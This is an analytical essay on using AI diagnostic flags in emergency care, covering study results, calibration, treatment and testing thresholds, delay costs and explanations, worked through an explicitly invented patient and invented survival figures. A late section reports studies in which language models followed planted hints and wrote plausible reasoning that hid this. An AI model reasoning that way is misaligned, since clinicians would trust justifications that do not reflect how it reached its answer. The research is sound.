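The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the least information was available. That is encouraging for time-critical decisions, though the gap between o1 and the better physician at that stage was nine patients. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 cases, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports results of 67% for the AI and 55% for physicians.

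The physicians worked from text alone and were not emergency specialists, so the study doesn't compare the AI with the doctor who would be at the bedside. Including the correct diagnosis in a list of five is also much weaker support for giving a dangerous drug than naming it as the single diagnosis. However, o1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO chooses its own questions and tests. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a program that coordinates a simulated panel of experts, which revises its hypotheses as results come in. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it reached the right diagnosis in 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 46.8% for physicians who could consult reference works. The 80.3% is its accuracy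 after testing, and the 30-minute scan in the invented case is the kind of test such a system might order, so the figure can't be used as the accuracy of a flag that appears before the scan.

The same caution applies to MIRA, an AI agent that takes histories, orders tests and plans treatment in a simulated records system. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA was right in 88.9% of more than 500 emergency cases, with a second AI playing the patient. The cases came from only eight disease categories, which makes the task easier than diagnosing emergency patients who could have any condition. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), the paper on MIRA, reports that MIRA outperformed physicians, and calls for studies in real care.

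*Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* compared three ChatGPT models with emergency specialists. The models got 97% to 99% of diagnoses right and the specialists got 92%, but the paper found no clear evidence that the AI was better. With scores this high, the cases were probably too easy to reveal much of a difference.

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that language models did badly with partial information. They gave six models conversations between a nurse and a patient, a portion at a time, and asked how urgent each case was. On a scale of agreement with the correct urgency level, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, and the best model scored 0.295. The models focused on the patient's first complaint and made poor use of later information.

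The tasks were different, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the Boston result. In Boston, o1 suggested diagnoses from a finished nurse's note, so a nurse had already decided what to ask and what to write down. Most of the conversations in the urgency study were also written by a language model, and only 50 of the 475 by clinicians. A hospital should test its system on information in the form the system will receive in practice.

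Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study of everyday use in which nurses with an AI tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. The tool helped nurses judge urgency but did not give a diagnosis.

None of these studies measured how often a single, immediate diagnosis is right for patients in shock. Overall accuracy may be a poor guide here, since the sickest patients are hard to diagnose. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that diagnostic errors are more than twice as common in emergency intensive care as on general wards.

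### Stated confidence and abstention

A less accurate system could still be useful if it gave low probabilities when it was likely to be wrong. The evidence suggests that language models do this poorly, though most of it comes from exam questions and older models. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar et al., 2025) tested 12 models on nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The less accurate models tended to express more confidence. GPT-4o showed the largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, but its average confidence was only 5.4 percentage points higher when it was right.

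A model that is better at diagnosis may not be better at estimating probabilities. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, included the right or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of 70 difficult published cases, compared with 72.9% for the older GPT-4. When they asked both models to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test, the two did about equally well on most questions. That comparison used only five cases and checked the estimates against probabilities from the medical literature rather than patient outcomes.

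Miscalibration may do the most harm when the system appears certain. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed better overall when they could see how certain the AI was, but worse when it indicated high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking.

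A system can also *abstain*, meaning it gives no diagnosis. To measure whether it abstains when it should, a hospital needs to know both how many cases the system answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose a system would be right in 80 of 100 cases if it answered them all. If it abstains in 20 cases, 15 of which it would have got wrong, it is right in 75 of the remaining 80, or 94%. If it abstains in 20 cases at random, the clinician loses 20 answers and accuracy stays at about 80%.

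Griot and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, tested 12 models by adding options such as "I don't know" to medical exam questions and sometimes removing the correct answer. The models often chose a wrong answer confidently instead of indicating that none was correct. Newer models may abstain more appropriately, but a hospital would have to test that on emergency patients. It should also check which patients get no answer, because a system that abstains mainly on patients in shock could be highly accurate on the patients it does diagnose and still be of no use in the invented case.

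### Errors that an average can hide

Accuracy figures usually count all mistakes equally, but some are much more dangerous than others. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients flagged for embolism don't have one. A clot-dissolving drug is far more dangerous for those 20 if many of them are bleeding internally than if they mostly have pneumonia. The positive predictive value is 80% either way, so the hospital should also find out what the wrongly flagged patients had.

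Brodeur and colleagues used 18 teaching cases to check whether o1-preview left out diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Based on the information available at arrival, its answers included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than physicians. In the worst quarter of cases, o1-preview's answers included 62% or fewer.

A model may have learned a misleading pattern, as one did when it rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. If the pattern affects only a few patients, the mistake barely changes the model's average accuracy.

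Agreement between the clinician and the system can also be misleading, because both may be relying on the same incomplete record. Suppose the triage note for the invented patient mentions that she is breathless but not that her stools have been black. The system might flag a clot, and a hurried doctor who already suspects one might take the flag as confirmation. Asking her family about bleeding would be a better check than rereading the note.

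## Calculating whether to treat now or test first

The clinician can compare giving the clot-dissolving drug at once with scanning first by using the hospital's estimate of how often the system's flags are right and the patient's chance of survival under each choice. No study provides those survival figures for someone in her condition, so the ones in this table are invented. She gets heparin in every case.

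| | Drug now | Drug after 30 minutes | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a clot | 80% | 68% | 35% |
| She has no clot | 88% | 88% | 95% |

If she has a clot, each minute of delay lowers her chance of survival with the drug by 0.4 percentage points. A half-hour delay would therefore cause 12 more deaths per 100 patients with clots, slightly more than the 1 to 10 suggested by similar emergencies.

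The calculation uses invented death rates for patients with a clot, 20% with prompt treatment and 65% without the drug. *A Practical Clinical Approach to Navigate Pulmonary Embolism Management* estimates that about 30% of high-risk patients die within 30 days, which falls between the two. But the invented rates imply that the drug saves 45 lives per 100 patients with a clot, a far larger benefit than the four small trials can support, so the conclusions need checking against figures less favourable to the drug.

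### The treatment threshold

In the simplest version of the problem, no test is available and the clinician decides only whether to give the drug. If the patient has a clot, the drug raises her chance of survival from 35% to 80%, a benefit *B* of 0.45. If she has no clot, it lowers her chance from 95% to 88%, a harm *H* of 0.07.

Let *p* be the probability that she has a clot. On average, the drug adds *pB* to her chance of survival and takes away (1 − *p*)*H*. Giving it is the better choice when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

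*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the *treatment threshold*, which here is 0.07 / 0.52, or 13.5%. It is low because the drug helps a patient with a clot over six times as much as it harms a patient without one.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer published this rule in 1975. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter based on their work, notes that the threshold is 50% only when the benefit and the harm are equal. It also reports that many physicians would start an anticoagulant such as heparin at a 5% to 10% chance of embolism if the patient could not have the definitive scan. The formula implies that these physicians consider the harm of anticoagulants to be between a nineteenth and a ninth of the benefit.

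The formula fails if doctors define the disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues show in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the formula then counts the outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. The invented case avoids this problem because a scan establishes whether there is a clot, and survival measures the benefit.

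### Thresholds for testing

Doctors can usually test before treating, so a treatment threshold of 13.5% doesn't mean that everyone with a 14% chance of a clot should get a dangerous drug. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added a test to the calculation and derived two more thresholds. Below the *testing threshold*, doctors should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, they should treat without testing. Between the two, they should test and base treatment on the result.

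Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the formulas in full. If *s* is the test's sensitivity, *c* its specificity and *h* the harm it does to each patient, they are

testing threshold = ((1 − *c*)*H* + *h*) / ((1 − *c*)*H* + *sB*)

test-treatment threshold = (*cH* − *h*) / (*cH* + (1 − *s*)*B*)

Suppose a harmless scan has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If it took no time, the testing threshold would be 0.9% and the test-treatment threshold would be 60%.

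At the upper figure, a 60% chance of a clot, a negative scan lowers the patient's chance to 13.5%, which is exactly the treatment threshold. If she starts above 60%, she should get the drug even after a negative scan, so there is no point in doing one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes the same situation in Uganda, where some patients with HIV were so likely to have tuberculosis that a negative test would not have justified withholding treatment.

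### How delay changes the thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer's formulas have no variable for time. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, added one by making the value of treatment depend on when it starts. They write this value as a *utility*, *u*(*A*, *D*, *t*), where *A* is the action, *D* is what is wrong with the patient and *t* is the time of the action.

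Horvitz and Rutledge measure the loss from delay by asking someone to imagine an instant cure that might instead kill them painlessly. The person states the highest risk of death they would accept to get the cure rather than ordinary treatment at a given time. Someone might accept a 20% risk to avoid ordinary treatment now and a 32% risk to avoid it in half an hour, so for that person the delay is as bad as a 12% risk of death. Horvitz and Rutledge count such losses in *micromorts*, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the invented patient has a clot, she loses 4,000 micromorts a minute. The invented figures count only survival, but the method can also include disability, which matters for a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain.

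As the drug's benefit falls, the treatment threshold rises. The benefit to a patient with a clot is 0.45 now, 0.33 after half an hour and 0.21 after an hour, while the harm to a patient without one stays at 0.07. The threshold therefore rises from 13.5% to 17.5% and then to 25%. After about 72 minutes it passes 30%, and a clinician who still thinks the chance of a clot is 30% should no longer give the drug without a test.

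The threshold can also fall. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so a clinician should recalculate the threshold if the patient's condition changes.

Horvitz and Seiver use the same utilities to define the *expected cost of delayed action*. If *E*(*A*, *t*) is the average utility of taking action *A* at time *t*, weighted by the probability of each possible disease, then

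expected cost of delay = max *E*(*A*, 0) − max *E*(*A*, *t*)

where "max" means the value of the best available action. If the chance of a clot is 80%, giving the drug now results in 81.6% survival. Giving it 30 minutes later, having learned nothing in the meantime, results in 72.0%. The delay costs 9.6 lives per 100 patients. If the chance of a clot is 30%, it costs only 3.6, because fewer patients have a clot and only they lose by waiting.

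This formula assumes that the team acts correctly after the wait. Horvitz and Seiver also give a version that allows for mistakes by weighting each later action by its probability. If the team has a one-in-ten chance of failing to give the drug after the delay, perhaps because of a shift change, the loss at 80% rises from 9.6 to 12.1 lives per 100.

### The longest wait worth accepting

If a scan is perfectly accurate and takes 30 minutes, patients with a clot get the drug late and patients without one avoid it. With an 80% chance of a clot, average survival is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 73.4%.

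| | 80% chance of a clot | 30% chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug now | 81.6% survive | 85.6% survive |
| Scan first | 73.4% survive | 86.9% survive |
| Neither scan nor give the drug | 47.0% survive | 77.0% survive |

At 80%, scanning first costs about 8 lives per 100 patients. At 30%, it saves about 1.

The same comparison shows how long a perfect test can take before it stops being worthwhile. If the clinician would otherwise give the drug, testing first spares patients without a clot the harm of the drug, a gain of (1 − *p*)*H*. It costs patients with a clot *k* per minute, an average loss of *pkt* after *t* minutes. The two are equal when

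*t* = (1 − *p*)*H* / (*pk*)

If *k* is 0.004, the longest acceptable wait is 4.4 minutes when the chance of a clot is 80% and 41 minutes when it is 30%. The half-hour scan is therefore far too slow at 80% but fast enough at 30%.

The drug's total benefit, *B*, doesn't appear in this formula because patients with a clot get the drug either way, and the test only delays it. *B* does affect whether the clinician would treat without a test. If the chance of a clot is below the treatment threshold, the patient wouldn't get the drug without a scan, so a harmless, perfectly accurate scan is worth doing for as long as the drug could still help.

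If the length of the wait is fixed, the clinician can solve for the probability instead. Treating now is better than a perfect test when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *kt*)

This is the treatment threshold with *B* replaced by *kt*, the benefit lost during the wait. For the half-hour scan it is 0.07 / 0.19, or 37%.

If many of the wrongly flagged patients were bleeding internally, the drug might kill 30 of every 100 patients without a clot instead of 7. The longest acceptable wait at 80% would then be 19 minutes, still less than the scan takes. But if the drug's death rate stayed at 7 in 100 and the clot did its harm much more slowly, at 0.02 percentage points a minute, the acceptable wait would be 88 minutes and the clinician should scan.

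### Tests that make mistakes

At a 30% chance of a clot, using the less accurate scan (90% sensitivity and 95% specificity) before deciding on treatment gives 85.7% survival, almost the same as the 85.6% from treating at once. Scanning first loses its advantage mainly because the scan misses some patients' clots.

If the chance of a clot is 80%, this scan would only delay treatment. A negative result would still leave a 30% chance of a clot, well above the 17.5% treatment threshold that applies after half an hour, so the clinician would give the drug whatever the scan showed.

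Including the delay lowers the test-treatment threshold for this scan from 60% to 30%. The formula becomes

*cH* / (*cH* + (1 − *s*)*B* + *skt*)

and the new term, *skt*, is the harm of the delay to patients whose clots the scan finds.

A quick test can be worth doing even if it is much less accurate than a slower one. Suppose the bedside heart ultrasound, which has a specificity of 64%, takes 5 minutes and detects 90% of clots (the time and detection rate are invented). If the chance of a clot is 30% and the clinician gives the drug only after a positive ultrasound, 86.8% of patients survive, compared with 86.9% for the perfect half-hour scan.

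Combining the two tests raises survival further, to 87.8%. After a positive ultrasound, the chance of a clot is 52%, which is above the 37% threshold, so the clinician should give the drug at once. After a negative ultrasound, the chance is 6%, and the clinician can send her for the scan. If the chance of a clot before testing is 80%, however, survival is 79.9% with this sequence and 81.6% with immediate treatment.

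These results depend on the AI system and the ultrasound making unrelated mistakes. Böttcher and Felder make a similar assumption about combined tests and acknowledge that real results may be correlated. For example, long-standing lung disease can make a patient breathless and strain the right side of her heart, so it might cause false positives from both the AI system and the ultrasound. A positive ultrasound would then add less evidence for the diagnosis than calculated.

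Another simplification makes testing look less useful than it is, which leads to too little testing. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan points out that the threshold formulas assume every test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. But many tests give results on a scale, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. If a clot is very likely, a doctor measuring heart strain could count milder strain as a positive result, so that fewer clots go undetected.

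### Tests that endanger the patient

A patient in shock may deteriorate on the way to the scanner or inside it, where staff can't reach her easily. At a 30% chance of a clot, the perfect scan saves 1.3 more lives per 100 patients than treating at once, so treating at once is better if moving patients to the scanner kills more than that. An ultrasound avoids this danger because the doctor does it at the bedside.

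Doctors sometimes give a clot-dissolving drug without first doing a scan. *Clot Without a Picture* (Talab, Nedzlek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 75-year-old man whose blood oxygen stayed below 83% despite the most support doctors could give without a breathing tube, which he had refused. He was too unstable for a CT scan. He had recently had surgery on a leg tendon, his chest X-ray was clear, and the team found no other cause for his low oxygen. Specialists in emergency medicine, cardiology and intensive care agreed at the bedside to give the drug. His oxygen recovered, a later CT scan showed clots in both lungs, and he left hospital in a stable condition.

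The case shows that doctors already sometimes treat before a scan, but not how often this goes well, since doctors are more likely to publish successes. The team also had reasons they could examine and discuss. With an unexplained flag, they might have had the same probability, but they would not have known which other causes had been ruled out.

Creager and colleagues take a similar view of delay once the diagnosis is known. They advise stabilising an unstable patient with an embolism before moving her to another hospital, and say that doctors should not delay widely available treatments such as the clot-dissolving drug.

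### When the probability itself is uncertain

So far *p* has been a single number, but the clinician may be unsure what it is. Horvitz and Rutledge show that if the clinician has to act immediately, only the average value of *p* matters. Suppose the clinician can't remember whether the hospital runs the AI system only on patients in shock, in which case 80% of flags are right, or on everyone short of breath, in which case 30% are. If both seem equally likely, the average is 55%, and giving the drug at once is better than scanning (83.6% survival against 80.2%).

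Uncertainty about *p* matters more if someone can reduce it quickly. A colleague might know which patients the system covers. There is a one-in-two chance that the answer will be 30%, in which case the clinician will scan instead and save 1.3 more lives per 100 patients. Asking therefore saves 0.65 lives per 100 on average, before counting the delay. Each minute of delay loses an average of 0.22 lives per 100, so a phone call is worthwhile if it takes less than about three minutes.

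Horvitz and Rutledge automated this kind of reasoning in an experimental program called Protos, which calculated the probability of a disease from a patient's findings. The calculation was slow on the computers of the time, but it produced a range for the probability that narrowed as it continued. Before each further step, Protos estimated whether a narrower range would be worth the delay. If not, it stopped and recommended the best action for the probability at the middle of the range.

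In one test, Protos had to recommend either dangerous ventilation for a life-threatening breathing problem or minor treatment for a reaction that would probably pass. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. On a less urgent version of the problem, it ran for 40 seconds, by which time the whole range was below the treatment threshold and further calculation could not have changed the recommendation.

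Another test involved a patient with very low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, like the woman in the invented case. The cause was either heart failure, which needs drugs that remove fluid, or low blood volume, which needs extra fluid. Either treatment could kill a patient with the other condition. Protos took 115 seconds to recommend treating heart failure. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made delay more harmful, Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before it had ruled out low blood volume.

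These were simplified problems with no real patients, and the utilities came from Rutledge, an emergency physician. Small changes in the assumed harm from delay sometimes changed the recommended treatment. Assuming more harm could even make Protos run longer, because the treatment threshold rose as the range narrowed and stayed inside it.

Modern computers would finish these calculations almost instantly, so computing time is no longer the main reason to wait. The same comparison applies to a scan, a phone call or a second opinion. Each is worth having only if it might improve the decision enough to justify the delay.

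### Treating the patient during the wait

The clinician can also make waiting less harmful. Horvitz and Seiver studied whether ambulance crews should treat injured people at the scene or drive straight to the hospital. They count treatment at the scene as subtracting some minutes from the disease's progress and adding the minutes spent giving the treatment.

In the invented case, a drug that raises the patient's blood pressure might do as much good as shortening the wait by 20 minutes and take 2 minutes to start. The half-hour scan would then do as much harm as a 12-minute delay. At a 30% chance of a clot, scanning first would save 3.5 lives per 100 patients, instead of 1.3 without the drug. At 80%, 12 minutes is still longer than the longest acceptable delay of 4.4 minutes, so the clinician should give the clot-dissolving drug at once. Creager and colleagues recommend drugs that support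 the circulation for patients in shock from an embolism, so the patient would probably get one anyway. Heparin can't be counted as further reducing the harm of waiting, because the survival figures already assume that she gets it.

Staff can also save time by working in parallel. If they prepare the clot-dissolving drug while she is in the scanner, she can have it as soon as the scan shows a clot. If preparing it takes five minutes, the clinician can use that time to examine her and ask her family about bleeding without delaying treatment.

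### If the survival figures are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows the survival figures, so the answer only looks precise. People who study thresholds accept much of this. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that researchers have not agreed on the best way to set a treatment threshold, despite several attempts. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors seldom use the model, partly because its thresholds differ so much from those seen in practice.

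A clinician can use the calculation without precise figures, as long as they know which side of the threshold the patient is on. The table shows how high the chance of a clot must be for treating now to be better than first doing a perfect scan that takes half an hour.

| Deaths caused by the wait, per 100 patients with a clot | Drug kills 2 per 100 without a clot | Drug kills 7 per 100 | Drug kills 30 per 100 |
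|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 88% | 97% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% | 75% |
| 12 | 14% | 37% | 71% |

If the chance of a clot is 30%, scanning first is better in all but two of the nine cells, those in which the drug is fairly safe and delay is very harmful. If the chance is 80%, treating now is better in every cell where the wait kills 10 or more patients per 100, even if the drug kills 30 of every 100 patients without a clot. When the wait kills only 1 per 100, scanning first is better unless the drug is fairly safe.

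These thresholds depend only on the ratio of the two harms. In the original example, the drug kills 7 per 100 patients without a clot and the wait kills 12 per 100 patients with one, a ratio of about 0.6. At an 80% chance of a clot, scanning would become better only if the ratio were nearly seven times as large. At 30%, treating now would become better if the ratio fell by about a quarter. The conclusion at 80% is much less sensitive to errors in the original figures, though the true harm from waiting could be less than a tenth of the invented figure.

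The mistakes also do unequal harm. Suppose the chance of a clot is 80% and the drug kills 7 in 100 patients who don't have one. If waiting for a scan kills only 1 in 100 patients with a clot, treating at once causes 0.6 more deaths per 100 patients than scanning first. If waiting kills 10 in 100, scanning first causes 6.6 more deaths per 100 patients than treating at once. As with *p*, only the average death rate from waiting matters, so treating at once is better if there is more than about a one-in-twelve chance that the higher rate is right.

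The calculation changes if internal bleeding is a serious possibility. If the drug kills 30 of every 100 patients without a clot, the clinician needs to be at least 72% sure that waiting would do more harm before giving the drug. A few questions about black stools, recent injuries and blood-thinning medicines could therefore affect the decision more than a better estimate of how quickly a clot kills.

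## Deciding whether an explanation is worth waiting for

An explanation takes time to produce and read, so the clinician can weigh its likely benefit against the delay, as with a scan. Most explanations are evidence about the model, not the patient, so they help only if they show that this output deserves more or less weight than the system's past accuracy suggests. To do this, an explanation must be *faithful*, meaning it correctly describes what led the model to its output, and the clinician must be able to check it in the time available.

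### What a system can show within minutes

*Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of making a heat map for an image. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each region of the image, as represented in one layer of the neural network, pushes the output towards the diagnosis. SHAP divides the image into patches, replaces some of them with content from other images, and records how the output changes. Both methods use the real model, but neither gives a single definitive map. A Grad-CAM map depends on which layer the user selects, so the same image and diagnosis can produce many different maps.

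Hicks and colleagues showed 54 medical professionals both kinds of map for ten images from bowel examinations. Most preferred an explanation to none, but their agreement on which map was more helpful was little better than chance. Even if they had agreed, that would not have shown which map was faithful.

For vital signs and blood results, the most common explanation is a list of the inputs that influenced the estimate most. SHAP can produce this too, by calculating how far each input moves the estimate from the average for other patients. Suppose the average is 30% and the invented patient's estimate is 80%. Given only her heart rate, the model would estimate 45%, and given only her blood pressure, 60%. Adding heart rate first attributes 15 points to it and 35 to blood pressure. Adding blood pressure first attributes 30 points to it and 20 to heart rate. SHAP averages the two orders, which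 gives 17.5 points for heart rate and 32.5 for blood pressure. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the averages.

The list describes the model's arithmetic fairly well, but *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* warns that such explanations do not establish causes on their own.

Different methods can also produce different lists. LIME, another common method, runs the model on slightly altered versions of the patient's data and fits a simple formula to the results. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians lists from two methods for the same correct alert. One list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alert, and the other left it out.

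A *what-if* explanation comes from changing one of the patient's details and running the model again. It might show that the invented patient's estimate would fall from 80% to 55% if her heart rate were 80 instead of 118. This is faithful in a narrow sense, because the model would give that output. But it covers only the changes someone tried, and it doesn't mean that slowing her heart would make a clot less likely.

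Some systems show *similar past cases*, usually the stored patients whose data are closest to the new patient's. These cases may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output, but they can still be evidence about the disease. If 16 of the 20 most similar patients had a clot, that is some evidence that the new patient has one, though it isn't independent of the model's output if the model learned from the same patients.

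A language model can also write out its reasoning in seconds, but checking it takes longer. The times in this table are guesses that apply to a clinician who already knows the patient and is used to the display.

| Explanation | What the clinician would have to check | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Whether the coloured region could show the disease | 10 to 30 seconds |
| List of influential inputs | Whether the values are right and move the estimate in a medically sensible direction | 15 to 60 seconds |
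| What-if change | Whether that detail should matter so much | 15 seconds per change |
| Written reasoning | Whether each claim matches the record, and what the text leaves out | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Similar past cases | Whether they resemble the patient in the ways that matter, and how doctors confirmed the diagnoses | Several minutes |

Tired or inexperienced staff would need longer to understand an explanation. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff thought of explained outputs and found that staff had trouble interpreting SHAP charts. In one of those studies, a clinician worried about the "mental gymnastics" that a display would require at three in the morning.

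### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Written reasoning is the hardest kind of explanation to trust, even though it is the easiest to read. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) surveys ways to grade such reasoning and identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in what the grading methods measure.

Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, inventing some of the arithmetic. Researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

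Something similar could happen in an emergency department. If a nurse had written "clot?" in the invented patient's notes, a language model might adopt the nurse's guess and justify it with the patient's heart rate and blood pressure. The clinician would then mistake the nurse's guess for a second opinion.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily hints mislead ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro by adding a line to each of 100 medical exam questions naming a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it about as often as the others.

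In another test, each model quoted the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They see this as likely evidence that the models justified their answers afterwards. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who recognised a heart attack from the patient's pain, electrocardiogram and blood test would give the same answer without the pain, even though they had used it in their reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time underestimates how much the steps matter.

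*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. Removals had an effect less often when the original answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. Alternatively, wrong answers may be less stable, so that almost any edit can change them. The data fit this second explanation, because removals had the most effect on answers that also varied when the researchers repeated the question.

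In the same study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. Some of that difference may come from wording. Still, a clinician who asks a second model and gets the same diagnosis shouldn't assume both models found the same evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text has to leave things out, so an explanation that fails the hint test by not mentioning the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. When models had more room to write, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. But lack of room can't fully explain the medical results, because Afolabi and colleagues tightly limited the length of Claude's answers and Claude still mentioned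 the hint most often.

An incomplete explanation can mislead the clinician as much as an unfaithful one. For example, the model might leave out the nurse's guess either because it shortened its reasoning or because it invented it. The clinician can protect against this omission by reading the triage note before the model's reasoning.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best case for explanations comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). Researchers trained several kinds of model on the same hospital records, hoping to identify low-risk patients who could recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model made of readable rules included a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

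Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that it lowers the risk of death accurately described the records. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care they received there made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withheld that care. The researchers expected the neural network to have learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed, so they decided not to use it on patients.

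Ordinary validation would probably have missed this flaw, because testing the network on more past patients would have confirmed that those with asthma rarely died. The prediction was right about patients who got intensive care, but using it to justify withholding that care would have been dangerous. Judging a system only by its record can miss such flaws whenever doctors' past treatment influenced the outcomes the model learned to predict.

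Caruana and colleagues later trained an interpretable model on pneumonia records. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models, and the asthma pattern appeared as a separate term that an expert could see and correct.

A post-hoc explanation might also have exposed the neural network's flaw. Someone could have changed "asthma" from no to yes and watched the predicted risk fall. *Explainable AI in medicine* (Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes, 2025) reports that heat maps have revealed image models that relied on irrelevant features.

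*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes between not knowing why a model gave an output and not knowing how its training data produced its internal settings. An explanation of the output would have shown that asthma lowered the estimate. To recognise the danger, doctors also needed to know that asthma was harmful, and to find the cause, they needed to know how hospitals had treated those patients. The project's doctors had time to work this out because they were developing a model, not treating someone in shock. A hospital can look for the same kind of flaw before it switches a system on.

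### What an explanation is worth for the invented patient

The hospital may not find every flaw, so the clinician could still learn something useful from an explanation at the bedside. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is misled about the invented patient. Her chance of a clot is 10% if the model is misled and 80% if it is not. Suppose also that an explanation would always reveal whether the model is misled. To keep the first calculation simple, assume no scan is available, so the clinician can only give or withhold the clot-dissolving drug.

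Without an explanation, her average chance of a clot is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or 73%. That is far above the 13.5% treatment threshold, so the clinician gives the drug.

If the explanation reveals that the model is misled, the clinician withholds the drug. This spares the 90% of patients in these cases who have no clot from the drug's harm, saving 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.063 lives per misled case. The other 10% lose the drug's benefit, which loses 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 lives per misled case. The net gain is 0.018, or 1.8 lives per 100 misled cases. Only a tenth of cases are misled, so the explanation saves an average of 0.18 lives per 100 patients.

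In the other 90% of cases, waiting for the explanation only delays treatment. Of these patients, 80% have a clot, and each minute of delay lowers their chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 lives per 100 patients per minute. The explanation saves 0.18 lives per 100 patients, so it is worth waiting for up to 0.18 / 0.288 = 0.625 minutes, or about 38 seconds.

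In general, if *q* is the chance that the model is misled and *r* is the chance of a clot when it is, the longest wait worth accepting is

*t* = *q*((1 − *r*)*H* − *rB*) / ((1 − *q*)*pk*)

where *p* is the chance of a clot when the model is not misled, and *B*, *H* and *k* are the drug's benefit, its harm and the loss per minute, as before.

If the drug would kill 30 of every 100 patients without a clot, *H* is 0.30. Withholding it then saves 22.5 lives per 100 misled cases, and it is worth waiting nearly 8 minutes for the explanation. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

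| Assumption | Longest wait if the drug kills 7 per 100 without a clot | Longest wait if it kills 30 per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No scan available | 38 seconds | 7.8 minutes |
| Clinician can order the perfect half-hour scan if the model is misled | 1 minute 45 seconds | 8.8 minutes |
| No scan, and the explanation reveals only half of the flaws | 19 seconds | 3.9 minutes |
| No scan, and half an hour's delay kills only 1 per 100 patients with a clot | 7.5 minutes | 94 minutes |

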